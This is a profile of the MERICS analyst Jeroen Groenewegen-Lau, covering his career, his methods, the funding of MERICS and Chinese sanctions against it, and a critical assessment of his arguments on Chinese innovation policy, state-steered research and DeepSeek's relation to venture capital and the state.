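# Jeroen Groenewegen-Lau on China's science, technology and AI innovation policy

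## Who Groenewegen-Lau is and what he studies

Jeroen Groenewegen-Lau is a Dutch-born analyst of Chinese science and technology policy at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a think tank in Berlin. He studies how the Chinese state funds and steers research, and how much of that research ends up in products. Much of his writing is about what Chinese officials call the innovation chain, the sequence from basic research through development to mass production, which the government wants to align with national goals. He also studies the artificial intelligence (AI) industry, though he has written at greater length about quantum technology and biotechnology.

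### Career

He studied Chinese popular music before he turned to science policy. A native of Naaldwijk in the Netherlands, he entered Leiden University in 1998, took a master's degree in Chinese languages and cultures with a thesis on the underground rock band Tongue, and stayed on for a doctorate. He wrote his dissertation, *The performance of identity in Chinese popular music* (2011), under the name Groenewegen. According to its abstract, it compares the pop star Faye Wong, the rock band Second Hand Rose and the electrofolk musician Xiao He. These studies gave him the Chinese that his later method depends on.

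After his doctorate he lived in Beijing, according to Norient's author note, *Jeroen Groenewegen*. The fullest account of the years that followed is *Jeroen Groenewegen-Lau* (2025), a short biography that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, issued when he testified there. He spent more than ten years in China altogether. In 2017 he set up the education, science and innovation section at China Policy, a research and advisory company in Beijing, and led it until December 2020.

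By December 2021 he was publishing at MERICS, where he became Head of Program for Science, Technology and Innovation. Most biographies of him still give that outdated title. By the end of July 2026, *Industrial Policy and Technology*, MERICS's running list of publications and experts, gave his title as Lead Analyst and his fields as "strategic emerging industries", research collaboration and technology transfer. An earlier MERICS list, which runs to at least October 2025, still gave his title as Head of Program, so it changed between the two lists.

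### Works and methods

His main works since 2022, in order:

- June 2022: MERICS's *China's innovation ecosystem*, with his colleague Jacob Gunter, on the part European companies play in Chinese innovation.
- February 2023: Groenewegen-Lau and Laha (2023), in *Controlling the Innovation Chain*, describe how Beijing is reorganising its research grants, laboratories and high-tech zones.
- April 2023: MERICS's *China's innovation system and the localization dilemma*, again with Gunter, on how European companies arrange their research in China to limit the risks.
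- December 2023: a report with Rebecca Arcesati on the party-state's management of data.
- March 2024: Groenewegen-Lau (2024), in *Whole-of-Nation Innovation*, asks whether the socialist system gives China an edge in science and technology.
- April 2024: a report with Antonia Hmaidi on China's place in the global competition for talent.
- June 2024: a comment urging Europe to end its quantum research with China. A longer report on Chinese quantum policy, with Hmaidi, followed in December.
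- December 2024: a comment on the Communist Party's habit of pushing private initiatives aside in its impatience for breakthroughs.
- April 2025: "DeepSeek's success masks China's weakening innovation model", his best-known piece on AI, about the Chinese start-up DeepSeek.
- April 2025: a report with Alexander Brown on the rise of Chinese biotechnology.
- June 2025: Groenewegen-Lau (2025), in *How China's Biotech Is Changing Global Ecosystems*, testifies to the US commission about deals between Chinese and Western drug companies.
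- June 2025: Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter (2025), in *The trade-offs of innovating in China in times of global technology rivalry*, close the series on European companies that began in 2022.
- March 2026: a comment on the drug maker AstraZeneca and its research in China.

His main method is close reading. He follows a phrase from a party speech through plans, ministry notices and articles by Chinese academics, noting what officials attach to it and in what order. In the 2024 brief, for instance, Groenewegen-Lau notices that Chinese ministries and think tanks consistently call first for consolidating existing leads, then for upgrading traditional industry, and only then for faster innovation. He takes the order as a sign of Beijing's priorities. This is reasonable, but the order is evidence of what officials want others to believe their priorities are, and it is little evidence of where the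 money goes. Some documents are also never published, including Beijing's science and technology plan for 2021 to 2035, which would have been the obvious one to read.

Groenewegen-Lau also does quantitative work. For the 2023 report, he and Laha collected records of National Key R&D Projects, the main state grants for applied research, from the website of China's science ministry. They worked out each project's serial number, searched by hand for the missing numbers, and concluded that these were probably cancelled projects. To find the share that went to robotics, they started with a few keywords, added words that often appeared near them, and removed false matches, such as exoskeletons unrelated to robots. They counted 124 robotics projects among the 5,262 launched between 2016 and 2021, or about 2.4 percent.

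The ministry stopped publishing the size of each grant in 2018, so for later years a small project adds as much to the count as a very large one. The figures for state key laboratories (research laboratories with central government recognition and steady funding, ranked below the national laboratories) are rougher. Groenewegen-Lau and Laha started from 469 laboratories in a dataset by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, while the official total is 533, and they included some laboratories that had since lost their status. The trends over time are probably sound, but the exact totals are unreliable.

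He uses other sources for industry. The biotechnology testimony rests on investment figures and the value of licensing deals. These are useful because they reflect sums that someone agreed to pay, though headline deal values usually include payments due only if a drug succeeds. The series with Gunter draws on surveys of and interviews with companies in the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China. Its last report also draws on a two-day conference with companies and industry associations in Berlin in December 2024. Chamber members can describe things that no policy document contains. But they chose to be in China and have a stake in how European governments treat that choice, and a survey of them will miss the companies that left.

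### Who covers AI at MERICS

Readers who know MERICS for its work on AI mostly know the work of Groenewegen-Lau's colleagues. MERICS lists Arcesati's fields as technology, digital policy and AI, Wendy Chang's as Chinese technology companies and emerging technologies including AI, and Hmaidi's as semiconductors and the geopolitics of technology. Those three wrote the institute's July 2025 report on Chinese self-reliance in AI, which covers everything from chips to large language models. Groenewegen-Lau studies who funds research, which laboratories get support, and what happens to start-ups when private investors retreat. None of the works listed above is about AI alignment, loss of control over AI systems or AI safety rules. Arcesati has written on those subjects, including in a 2024 profile of Shanghai AI Lab and its safety work.

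When Groenewegen-Lau writes about DeepSeek, he applies a general account of Chinese innovation to one company. The evidence he knows best concerns grants, laboratories and finance, so his argument about AI is weaker where it depends on what the models can do.

### MERICS, its funders and the sanctions

Stiftung Mercator, a private foundation, set up MERICS in 2013 because Germany had close economic and political ties with China but little research on the contemporary country, according to the foundation's *Explaining China*. The foundation was the only funder until 2018, as MERICS's *Advisory Board* records, and it still nominates one member of the institute's advisory board. Since 2019, MERICS has also sought other funding.

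MERICS is fairly open about its accounts. According to its *Transparency*, the 2024 budget was just under 4 million euros, and Stiftung Mercator provided 52.6 percent of it. The German government decided that year to add 500,000 euros annually, and the governments of France and Japan also support the research. Project money came from several German ministries, the European Commission and two British government departments, among others. The 56 paying members, 24 of them private, contributed about 240,000 euros, or some 6 percent of the budget.

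Two of these arrangements directly involve Groenewegen-Lau. The German research ministry pays for the China Tech Observatory, which follows Chinese progress in six fields, including AI, semiconductors, biotechnology and quantum technology. According to MERICS (2024), the grant is around 460,000 euros over three years, and he covers biotechnology and quantum technology. The same ministry funded the series with Gunter. The US State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research, a small intelligence agency that focuses on analysis, supported the 2023 report on the innovation chain.

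MERICS's rules forbid agreements with funders that fix a result in advance and money from anti-democratic actors. Outsiders cannot check how these rules work in practice. Funders plainly do influence the choice of question. When the observatory opened, Bettina Stark-Watzinger, then Germany's research minister, said that China was increasingly becoming a competitor and systemic rival in science, and welcomed a tool for judging the risks of cooperation.

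Work that starts from that question will tend to find risks. This is mainly a reason for caution about his recommendations, since his footnotes cite Chinese documents that anyone who reads the language can check. His findings also don't always support alarm. In the 2024 brief, he saw no public evidence that Beijing concentrates national resources on a short list of top priorities.

On 22 March 2021 the Chinese foreign ministry sanctioned ten Europeans and four European institutions, including MERICS. *Statement by European Research Institute Directors*, published by the Berlin foreign policy institute SWP, describes this as retaliation for European Union sanctions on Chinese officials over human rights abuses in Xinjiang. Liu (2021), in *Scholars Rally to Defend Colleagues Sanctioned by Beijing*, reported for Voice of America that the ministry accused its targets of spreading "lies and disinformation".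 MERICS rejected the allegations. OpenSanctions, an unofficial database, lists the institute among China's targets in its entry *Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS)* but gives no current status.

In practice, the sanctions barred MERICS scholars from travelling to China, according to Times Higher Education's *China steps up targeting of European academics* (2021). Groenewegen-Lau had left China Policy three months earlier. He knows the country from living there for a long time, but a ban like this makes it hard to keep that knowledge current. It also helps explain why his reports rely so much on documents, datasets and European companies in China. The sanctions could also have left MERICS with a grudge, but that is hard to test, so it is better to look at the evidence for each claim.

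### Plans, the party and self-reliance

China sets science policy through plans. Every five years the state issues a national plan for the economy and society; the fourteenth covered 2021 to 2025, and the fifteenth covers 2026 to 2030. Ministries then write plans for single industries. The robotics plan, which Groenewegen-Lau and Laha cite, set targets of at least 20 percent annual revenue growth and three to five robotics clusters by 2025. The state also has longer-term strategies, such as Made in China 2025, an industrial programme from 2015, and the Innovation-Driven Development Strategy of 2016, which made the innovation chain part of official policy. Targets in these plans are statements of intent, and China has missed several of them.

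The Communist Party has authority over the ministries. From the late 1970s, under the policy of "reform and opening up", the party took some of the politics out of science and left more decisions to markets and local governments. Groenewegen-Lau sees Xi Jinping, the party leader since 2012, moving in the opposite direction. In March 2023 Xi created a Central Science and Technology Commission and turned the science ministry into its supporting agency. He has also appealed to researchers directly, telling them in 2020 that "science has no borders, but scientists have motherlands".

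These efforts share the goal of technological self-reliance, which means making key technologies at home so that foreign governments cannot cut off China's access to them. Xi called for it in digital technology in 2016, several years before the American sanctions that people often take as its cause. According to Groenewegen-Lau and Laha, the goal became more urgent after 2018, because by then it was clear that Washington could deny Chinese firms technologies they needed.

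Washington's main instrument is the export control, a rule that forbids companies to sell certain goods abroad or requires them to apply for a licence first. The United States imposed controls on advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them in 2022 and widened them on 17 October 2023. American officials call the approach "small yard, high fence", meaning that it covers few technologies but guards them strictly. The effects went beyond chips. Arcesati (2024), in *China's AI Development Model in an Era of Technological Deglobalization*, notes that American technology giants reduced or stopped their AI research in China, and that the British chip start-up Graphcore had to pull out. There have since been exceptions to the controls. In March 2026 Chang wrote about Beijing's acceptance of H200 chips from the American company Nvidia and how it reconciled them with self-reliance.

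Since the goal is older than the controls, loosening them would probably not end it. Groenewegen-Lau and Laha argue that security increasingly drives the reorganisation of Chinese research, ahead of economic growth. That changes what counts as success, because a government afraid of losing an imported machine may pay for years for a worse domestic one that a government mainly seeking growth would have little reason to fund, if its laboratories and factories can produce it at all.

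## Can the Chinese state steer research into products?

Chinese officials picture the route from laboratory to factory as a chain, which suggests that government should find and fix the weak links. By 2016 Beijing had decided that it had too many research funds, public laboratories and development zones to steer any of them well. Groenewegen-Lau and Laha describe how it then merged programmes of each kind, ranked those that remained and told them to serve national needs, above all technological self-reliance.

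### Grants, laboratories and zones

From 2015 the government merged its scattered older research programmes into three tiers. The top tier has 16 megaprojects, on subjects such as aircraft engines and AI, which run for fifteen years or more and receive about 50 billion yuan each. The bottom tier is the National Natural Science Foundation, which awards around 20,000 small grants a year, mostly for basic research. The middle tier consists of the National Key R&D Projects, which are worth about 20 million yuan each and last three to five years. Many calls for these projects now include open competitions, in which officials and companies set a technical problem and invite researchers to solve it.

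The 5,262 key projects launched by 2021 cover 96 fields, from quantum control to cleaner coal. Groenewegen-Lau and Laha present the merger as a step towards central control. Formally it is, but the funder has made few choices about which fields to support, since it pays for something in nearly all of them.

Laboratories form a similar pyramid, with 20 national laboratories and research centres above the state key laboratories, which have to pass a review every five years to keep their central funding. Beijing has placed more state key laboratories inside companies, including Huawei and ZTE, because it expects company laboratories to do work closer to the market. China also has 173 national high-tech zones, districts meant to attract and support innovative companies. The zones produced 13.4 percent of China's economic output in 2021 and housed 84 percent of the state key laboratories, so research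 and industry have the best chance of meeting there.

Beijing missed its targets for new laboratories and zones by a wide margin.

| | Target for 2020 | Count in the 2023 report |
|---|---|---|
| State key laboratories | 700 | 533 |
| State key laboratories in companies | 270 | 184 |
| High-tech zones | 240 | 173 |

Groenewegen-Lau and Laha attribute the shortfall mainly to officials' growing concern about quality, which led them to slow approvals. Officials approved only five new high-tech zones after January 2018. The dates don't quite fit this explanation, since quality over quantity was official policy from 2016, but the laboratory targets date from 2018 and the plan for zones up to 2025 still aimed for 220. It looks more as if different offices wanted different things, which is the problem the reforms were supposed to fix.

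### The Shenyang robotics cluster

To show how the pieces fit together, Groenewegen-Lau and Laha return throughout their report to Shenyang, an industrial city in the northeast. Its leading robot maker, Siasun, grew out of the Shenyang Institute of Automation, a branch of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Siasun's founder, Qu Daokui, also sits on the academic committee of the institute's state key laboratory. In 2017 the science ministry gave Siasun 17 million yuan to develop algorithms that predict human behaviour, so that robots can work alongside people. The company did the research with the institute and several local universities, and later reported 18 patents from it. (An endnote identifies the grant as a different project, on equipment for testing industrial robots, so it is unclear which work produced the patents.)

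The institute's state key laboratory led a project on police drones, funded by a 24 million yuan grant from 2018. The researchers published joint papers and demonstrated a prototype to representatives of the Ministry of Public Security and the Academy of Military Sciences.

At its first review, in 2012, the laboratory was rated "good" and learned that a better rating would take more papers in indexed journals. It published 64 such papers in 2017 and was rated "excellent". Three years later the government turned against measuring research by counting papers. The laboratory's director, Yu Haibin, had in any case said in 2016 that its mission was not to supply industry with mature technologies.

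The Shenyang case shows that a state institute, a laboratory and a company can share people and money and work in the same district, but not that this arrangement turns research into products. The recorded results are patents, papers and a prototype, with no sales figures or estimate of how many imports Siasun replaced. Shenyang is also an easy case, because Siasun came out of the institute it works with and the drone project had the police as a ready customer. A university and a private company with no previous ties would face a much harder task.

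### The whole-of-nation system

Groenewegen-Lau's 2024 brief describes the idea behind these instruments. Since 2019 the party has promoted a "new-style whole-of-nation system", a policy of mobilising the state, researchers and firms together to solve strategic technology problems. The party claims that socialism lets China concentrate its power on great tasks in a way that market economies cannot.

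The model for state-steered research is the programme that gave China nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles within a few years, after the split with Moscow had cut off its main source of know-how. Groenewegen-Lau dates this to the late 1960s and early 1970s, though China tested its first atomic bomb in 1964. Under Mao, a Central Special Commission ran the programme. Groenewegen-Lau sees the Central Science and Technology Commission, created in 2023, as that commission's modern counterpart.

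MacroPolo's *The Technocracy* (2024) places the new commission at the level of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's innermost leadership. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang chairs it (Schindowski, Groenewegen-Lau and Zenglein, *Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages*, 2026). The reform was more than a gesture, since it had been in preparation for several years (Naughton, Cheung and colleagues, *Reorganization of China's Science and Technology System*, 2023). Observers disagree about the science ministry's remaining role. The Diplomat (2023) expected the ministry to handle the commission's administration, whereas MacroPolo describes a smaller ministry that no longer manages projects and has more time for strategy.

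It is harder to establish how far orders from the top reach into laboratories. Ahlers (2024), in *The Communist Party's Steering of China's Science, Technology, and Innovation System*, found that party secretaries had gained influence over recruitment, money and strategy, but that outside the social sciences and humanities, scientists still made most decisions about the content of research. Many of the secretaries are insiders. At Peking, Tsinghua and Huazhong universities, the president became party secretary in 2021 or 2022. She could find no clear effect on scientific output so far. Her findings are a useful check on the 2023 report, which mostly infers control from the organisation chart.

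The bomb is also a poor guide to most of what Beijing now wants, because it had one customer, who did not care much about the price, and other countries had already shown that it worked. Groenewegen-Lau similarly expects the system to do best where China can copy an established technology, such as high-speed rail or navigation satellites, and worse where progress depends on private entrepreneurs, as he thinks it does in AI.

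Groenewegen-Lau compares the system to China's Olympic programme. Local contests feed a national selection, trusted partners run the contests, and results abroad show whether the training worked. Exports take the place of medals because Beijing distrusts local data about Chinese companies, and foreign customers have no reason to favour them. Apple and Tesla serve a similar purpose inside China, where officials can see how domestic rivals perform against them.

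This explains a good deal about solar panels and phones. It fits the whole-of-nation system less well, which is mainly meant to remove bottlenecks. A Chinese machine that replaces a banned import could be a success for Beijing even if it is never exported. Exports can also rise because subsidised factories make more than Chinese customers will buy.

### Is there a hidden list of priorities?

Groenewegen-Lau could find no current shortlist of priority technologies and no list of who is in charge of each, though one would expect both if Beijing were really concentrating the nation's resources. The nearest thing was a state-affiliated newspaper's series on 35 "stranglehold" technologies, which dates from 2018 (he gives 2016). He reports that Yutao Sun and Cong Cao, two scholars of Chinese science policy, recommend something close to picking a handful of technologies and putting somebody in charge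 of each. They point to the megaprojects of 2006 to 2020, which helped produce the BeiDou navigation satellites, Huawei's 5G equipment and the C919 airliner.

The lack of a public list of China's most urgent technology needs is weak evidence that Beijing has no clear priorities. American officials could use such a list to choose targets for export controls, so Beijing has a strong reason to keep one secret. Groenewegen-Lau partly concedes this when he writes that outsiders now struggle to see who wins the lobbying in Beijing. He adds that data on research funding, investment, publications and patents show no clear priorities either. These data are better evidence, but he discusses them in one sentence and gives no figures, and they would also omit secret programmes.

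Naughton, Xiao and Xu (2023), in *The Trajectory of China's Industrial Policies*, read much the same documents and suspect that a new structure is taking shape. They expect around 50 organisations, each coordinating national laboratories, institutes, universities and leading companies around one technology. Groenewegen-Lau objects that 50 is far too many to count as concentration. He would be right if the number were a finding, but Naughton and colleagues are guessing from published lists of 35 bottleneck technologies and 38 disruptive ones, and they say plainly that the evidence is insufficient.

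They also found that, across five provincial science plans, chips were the only field every province named among its most urgent bottlenecks. This counts against Groenewegen-Lau, because Beijing seems to have at least one overriding priority. His doubt still looks reasonable for most other fields, because nobody has produced public evidence of the concentration promised in the slogan.

### The two-layers problem

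Groenewegen-Lau thinks the deeper obstacle is what Chinese writers call the two-layers problem, the gap between academic research and what industry uses. China does well at early-stage research and large-scale production, but struggles to turn inventions into products that factories can make. Companies avoid risky basic research because they regard it as the state's job. Researchers often feel no urgency about industry's needs, as China's legislature complained in October 2023.

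Beijing has tried many ways to turn research into products, including pairing companies with universities, setting up research institutes that sell their services, and giving inventors more ownership of their patents. Groenewegen-Lau thinks progress is slow because the government wants researchers to behave like entrepreneurs while it tightens its own control.

Groenewegen-Lau's main evidence is that China's highly cited papers and patents have multiplied without a matching rise in total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from its labour and capital. This is a crude measure because it covers the whole economy, so a pandemic or a property slump can lower it even when laboratories and factories are working well together. His examples are more persuasive. China's internet giants began by adapting American models, and its makers of solar panels, batteries and drones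 built on ideas and components from abroad.

Payments for intellectual property give a more direct measure. In 2022 China paid 44.5 billion dollars to use foreign intellectual property and earned 13.3 billion from its own, according to Cao (2024), in *Innovation in China*. The gap has narrowed in relative terms, from about 33 dollars paid for every dollar earned in 2006 to little more than three in 2022.

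China is probably also weaker in basic research than this account implies. In 2019 Li Keqiang, then premier, blamed the strangleholds on weak basic research. Schindowski and colleagues note that basic research received less than 7 percent of Chinese research spending in 2024, while shares above 20 percent are common in developed countries. They add that Chinese researchers' habit of citing one another casts some doubt on the citation rankings. If the science is weaker than it looks, better links to industry will help less than Beijing hopes.

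In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that assessments of China focus too much on new inventions and too little on diffusion, the spread of technology through an economy. His essay for a wider audience, *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024), compares China to the Soviet Union. By 1970 the Soviets spent a larger share of their output on research than the Americans did, but their industries were slow to adopt the results. Ding finds that Chinese businesses have also been slow to adopt industrial robots, smart sensors and software. An international index of digital access and use ranked China 83rd, 67 places behind the United States.

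Groenewegen-Lau cites Ding but narrows the claim, arguing that China mainly has trouble spreading its own inventions. The two are partly talking about different things, since a country can make solar panels for the whole world while its ordinary companies put off buying software. But if Ding is right, the weakness extends well beyond China's own inventions, and much of it would remain even if universities and industry were perfectly linked.

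### Why Beijing turns to industry

Groenewegen-Lau concludes that Beijing directs industry much more successfully than science. He thinks this is why its main framework is now the modernized industrial base, a complete, advanced and secure manufacturing sector that keeps and upgrades traditional industries. In May 2023, Xi told the party's economic commission that China should improve its low-grade industries rather than simply push them out.

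China also has a strategic motive, because its leverage over other countries comes less from unique technologies than from its ability to make huge quantities cheaply. Western countries know how to make solar panels and drug ingredients, but replacing Chinese supplies would be very expensive. Keeping this position is expensive for China too. Manufacturing's share of the economy fell by about 6 percentage points between 2008 and 2020, to 26.3 percent. Beijing won back 1.4 points over the next two years while debts ballooned, and the effort competes with its promises to raise consumption and cut emissions.

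The 2024 brief describes the industrial base and the whole-of-nation system as overlapping policies in tension with each other. By 2026, Schindowski and colleagues describe them as parts of a cycle. A textile mill that buys robots becomes more competitive, and its orders help the robot maker grow and improve. A cycle is a better model than a chain because it allows demand to shape research. But this cycle is what Beijing intends, and textiles are a discouraging example. The industry has been slow to adopt robots, and only a handful of its large firms have qualified for the government's smart-factory scheme.

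The claim that Beijing steers industry well also needs qualifying. In an electric-vehicle programme that began in 2009, none of the selected cities reached its target, and companies faked sales to collect subsidies. The market grew rapidly only after 2020, following years of building charging stations and restricting licence plates for petrol cars. In chips, a national investment fund set up in 2014 helped create a successful memory-chip maker, Yangtze Memory, but it also led to a series of corruption cases. Schindowski and colleagues, who describe both examples, say they do not measure what the policies caused.

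Work by economists gives further reason for caution. SCCEI's *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*, a Stanford summary of research by Hanming Fang and others, reports that cities often copy one another's priorities, and that companies in the copycat cities earn less and are less productive. A CESifo working paper states its conclusion in its title, *PRC Industrial Policies Postdate Rather Than Lead Economic Activity*. If officials tend to back industries that are already growing, a list of China's industrial successes will make them look like better planners than they are. Groenewegen-Lau's comparison could still hold, since science may be even harder to steer than industry. But he supports it with a track record that doesn't separate the state's effect from what would have happened anyway.

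### What has changed since

Beijing has turned the state key laboratories it wants to keep into National Key Laboratories, in a reorganisation that was due to run until 2025. Chinese news outlets count more than 400 of the new laboratories, according to Schindowski and colleagues. There were 533 state key laboratories before, but the new count is unofficial, so it is not clear how many lost their status. Reviewers now judge the National Key Laboratories by their contribution to national strategic needs. Yet these laboratories still concentrate on fundamental research while separate engineering centres develop applications, so the reform has largely preserved the two layers.

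The grants have not become more selective. The key R&D programme had 42 priority areas under the thirteenth Five-Year Plan and 60 under the fourteenth, which supports Groenewegen-Lau's doubts about concentration. In its October 2025 text for the fifteenth plan, the party calls for combining "efficient markets" with a "proactive government", and for pursuing development and security together. Both ideas were already official policy, so the text leaves the balance between state and market roughly unchanged.

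Chip policy has changed more. Schindowski and colleagues, including Groenewegen-Lau, argue that since 2024 Ding Xuexiang and a team at the state planning agency have identified the bottlenecks, while Huawei has organised companies and research institutes to work on them. This closely resembles the topic owner that Groenewegen-Lau could not find in early 2024, and it emerged without any public announcement. They acknowledge that the evidence is thin, since China has no comprehensive public register of such appointments and their list of Huawei's partners relies partly on another analyst's educated guess.

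Appointing one company to organise its competitors has a drawback. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, reportedly has to reserve some of its advanced capacity for Huawei's phones. But the effort also includes one of the better examples of research leading to companies. The Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics has six National Key Laboratories and has produced 30 start-ups, twelve of which the government has certified as leading or promising manufacturers. The institute also holds patents with Huawei on a light source for the most advanced chip-printing machines, though in 2025 Huawei and its partners were still trying to build a machine they could use commercially.

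## Are China's AI companies a success of state policy?

In February 2024 Groenewegen-Lau thought state mobilisation might enable China to build its own machines for printing the most advanced chips. In doing so, China would be copying something that already works. He put AI in a different group, with solar panels, electric vehicles and internet platforms, where China had relied much more on private entrepreneurs. He wrote that the key test of the whole-of-nation system would be whether it could spur innovation by such entrepreneurs, and "so far, that looks unlikely".

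Groenewegen-Lau was doubtful because Beijing was asking what he considered the most conservative participants in the system to organise innovation and nurture start-ups: military organisations, old research laboratories, state-owned enterprises and public financial institutions. Large private companies were mostly absent from the official vision.

The state did have AI programmes. Groenewegen-Lau records that Beijing added AI to its science megaprojects in 2017, and that the first policy of the Central Science and Technology Commission was about "future industries", including AI. Neither is evidence that the programmes produced successful companies.

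The line between copying and inventing is also less clear in AI than his two groups suggest. Large language models were also an established technology once OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. Chinese companies and laboratories had 79 large models by May 2023, and many later ones built on LLaMA, a model from the American company Meta, as Arcesati reports in *China's AI Development Model in an Era of Technological Deglobalization*. By Groenewegen-Lau's own rule, the state should be fairly good at helping companies catch up in this way. His forecast makes more sense for frontier research, where nobody knows yet which approach will work.

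### The argument about DeepSeek

In early 2025, DeepSeek's efficient chatbot revived optimism about Chinese start-ups. In April, Groenewegen-Lau argued in *DeepSeek’s success masks China’s weakening innovation model* that one company's success was hiding a decline.

Groenewegen-Lau starts with venture capital, private investment in young companies in exchange for shares. It had been falling in China since 2021 and fell another 32 percent in 2024, to $33 billion. American companies received $178 billion that year and European companies $51 billion. In 2020, China's venture market was still one and a half times the size of Europe's.

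He writes that by 2024 China was producing about two new unicorns (start-ups valued at 1 billion dollars or more) a month, twice the European rate but only 40 percent of the American one. Xi asked that year why there were fewer, and the popular answer online was "because of you, Chairman".

Groenewegen-Lau blames the departure of foreign investors for much of this. They had given the first generation of Chinese internet companies money and advice on growth, expecting to sell their shares when the companies listed in New York. From around 2020 Beijing insisted on Chinese ownership of strategic technology companies, and he says this wrecked the ride-hailing company Didi's American listing in 2021. In 2025 Washington banned American venture capitalists from investing in Chinese AI, semiconductors and quantum computing.

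Beijing wants state money to fill the gap. Centrally owned state enterprises put 40 percent of their investment into emerging technologies in 2024, five percentage points more than the year before. In 2025 Beijing pledged a fund of 1 trillion yuan, about 127 billion euros, for emerging and future industries. Officials expect it to attract many times more private money. Groenewegen-Lau expects government guidance funds, which use state backing to try to draw in private investors, to keep choosing projects for political reasons.

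He argues that DeepSeek does not show that this system works, because its main source of money was its founder Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund. He says DeepSeek and five other celebrated start-ups from Hangzhou, including the robot maker Unitree, all benefited from Chinese innovation policy, but none emerged through guidance funds or state procurement. He concludes that the number of technology unicorns will continue to decline, and that Beijing should scale back its "techno-nationalism" if it wants another Alibaba.

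### What the venture figures miss

Venture capital is an indirect measure of innovation. By Groenewegen-Lau's own figures, China had about two thirds of Europe's venture capital in 2024 but twice its rate of new unicorns, so it produced roughly three times as many unicorns per dollar of venture capital. Either Chinese start-ups need much less money or much of their funding is missing from the data. DeepSeek's funding, for example, hardly appears in venture statistics because its founder pays for research out of his own hedge fund.

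The figures come from the American database Crunchbase. CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency data site that reposted Crunchbase's article, puts the 2024 total at 33.2 billion dollars, which implies about 49 billion for 2023. Caijing's *第三季度创投市场量额齐升 单季投融资超4000亿元* (2026), an article on Chinese start-up funding, uses the Chinese database IT Juzi and puts the 2023 total at 797 billion yuan, or about 110 billion dollars. IT Juzi probably includes more deals by state funds, and may also include larger and later investments that Crunchbase leaves out.

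Both databases show that funding fell, with IT Juzi's total dropping by 47 percent between 2021 and 2023. But the claim that China had fallen behind Europe depends on which database is used, and a broader count would raise the European total as well.

Groenewegen-Lau also uses figures for the whole economy to make a point about AI companies. *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (Tng and George, 2026), written for the data company PitchBook, counts AI deals separately.

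| | Venture capital in Chinese AI (billion dollars) | Deals |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 23.3 | 1,408 |
| 2022 | 12.1 | 1,170 |
| 2023 | 7.8 | 1,019 |
| 2024 | 11.0 | 917 |
| 2025 | 10.5 | 1,013 |
| 2026, to 12 April | 9.1 | 286 |

AI funding had collapsed too, but by 2024, the year of his alarming total, it was growing again, rising by about 40 percent while Chinese venture capital as a whole fell by a third. The article would have been more accurate about AI if it had said that investors were leaving nearly every other sector.

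His explanation for the decline is plausible but incomplete. Washington's 2025 ban can't have caused a fall that began in 2021, although investors may have anticipated it. According to figures that Arcesati cites, American investors joined 17 percent of deals in Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021. She concluded that restrictions on foreign investment would not much affect the sector's financing, but she thought China would lose the management experience and contacts that came with the money. Groenewegen-Lau also mentions a regulatory crackdown and weak growth, and either could have discouraged Chinese investors just as much.

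The article gives no example of a guidance fund making a bad political investment in AI. Caijing's November 2026 article supports the general complaint better. In it, Gao Chengyuan, a policy researcher in Guangdong, says that state investors still ask for buyback clauses and for companies to reinvest locally. A buyback clause obliges a company or its founder to buy back the investor's shares if, for example, the company fails to list in time. This makes a risky investment more like a loan, which is a poor way to fund research that will probably fail.

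### What DeepSeek owes to the state

One can reasonably argue that a decade of state planning prepared the way for China's rise in AI, even if no ministry singled out DeepSeek. The government published a national AI development plan in 2017. In 2021 its planning agency began a national computing network to pool scarce chips and move data processing to western provinces with cheap land and electricity. By March 2023 more than 30 cities were building or planning computing centres for AI. Developers of language models received subsidies for computing, and that summer the internet regulator softened its proposed rules for generative AI, as Arcesati describes.

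Peng Cheng Lab, which the Guangdong and Shenzhen governments set up in 2018, is the clearest case of direct help. Its computing system helped Huawei develop the PanGu language models on Huawei's own processors. An April 2023 review of Chinese language models, which Arcesati cites, found that government-sponsored laboratories like this one gave crucial support by pooling talent, money and equipment.

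The state's contribution to DeepSeek is harder to see. According to its December 2024 technical report, DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, so the model that paved the way for its breakthrough relied on American hardware rather than the domestic processors that Peng Cheng Lab was promoting. The state's role is easier to see in education. Liang studied at Zhejiang University, which is public, like the other leading Chinese universities where AI companies recruit. Arcesati cites a study by the think tank MacroPolo that found China had already overtaken the United States, by some measures, as a supplier of top AI talent.

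A private company in a country without those universities would have struggled to do what DeepSeek did. But the same graduates were available to every Chinese company and to the state laboratories, so their availability doesn't explain why a hedge fund's research group did it first. Peng Cheng Lab, one of those laboratories, has its own open language model, PengCheng Mind, but other Chinese developers followed DeepSeek's approach.

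The two views are therefore closer than they look. Groenewegen-Lau grants that the Hangzhou start-ups benefited from state policy. He objects to officials choosing companies and technologies. Paying for universities and power lines is also state policy, but it leaves those choices to others. His article would be stronger if it distinguished these two kinds of policy, because "state-led innovation" covers both, and only the kind in which officials choose is a problem for his argument.

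### A kinder verdict on biotechnology

Two months after the DeepSeek article, Groenewegen-Lau told the US-China commission that China's financing of biotechnology had "so far been relatively effective", judging it by how quickly companies found money at each stage of development. Guidance funds had eased the shortage of venture capital, and stock exchanges in Shanghai and Hong Kong let companies list before they had any revenue. But private funding for the sector had fallen to about 4.2 billion dollars in 2024, 28 percent of its 2021 peak.

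In the same testimony, he still calls guidance funds a poor replacement for venture capital, because they often come with demands for local jobs and tax revenue and tolerate failure less. The two judgements can both be right, because foreign drug companies made up much of the shortfall by paying for licences, while AI start-ups that give their models away have no comparable income.

Still, the testimony weakens the April article. Biotechnology lost nearly three quarters of its private funding and remained productive, so a fall in venture capital does not necessarily mean a fall in innovation. Through the stock exchange reforms, the state also made it easier for private investors to take risks, a possibility that gets little attention in the DeepSeek article.

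### Good models don't settle it

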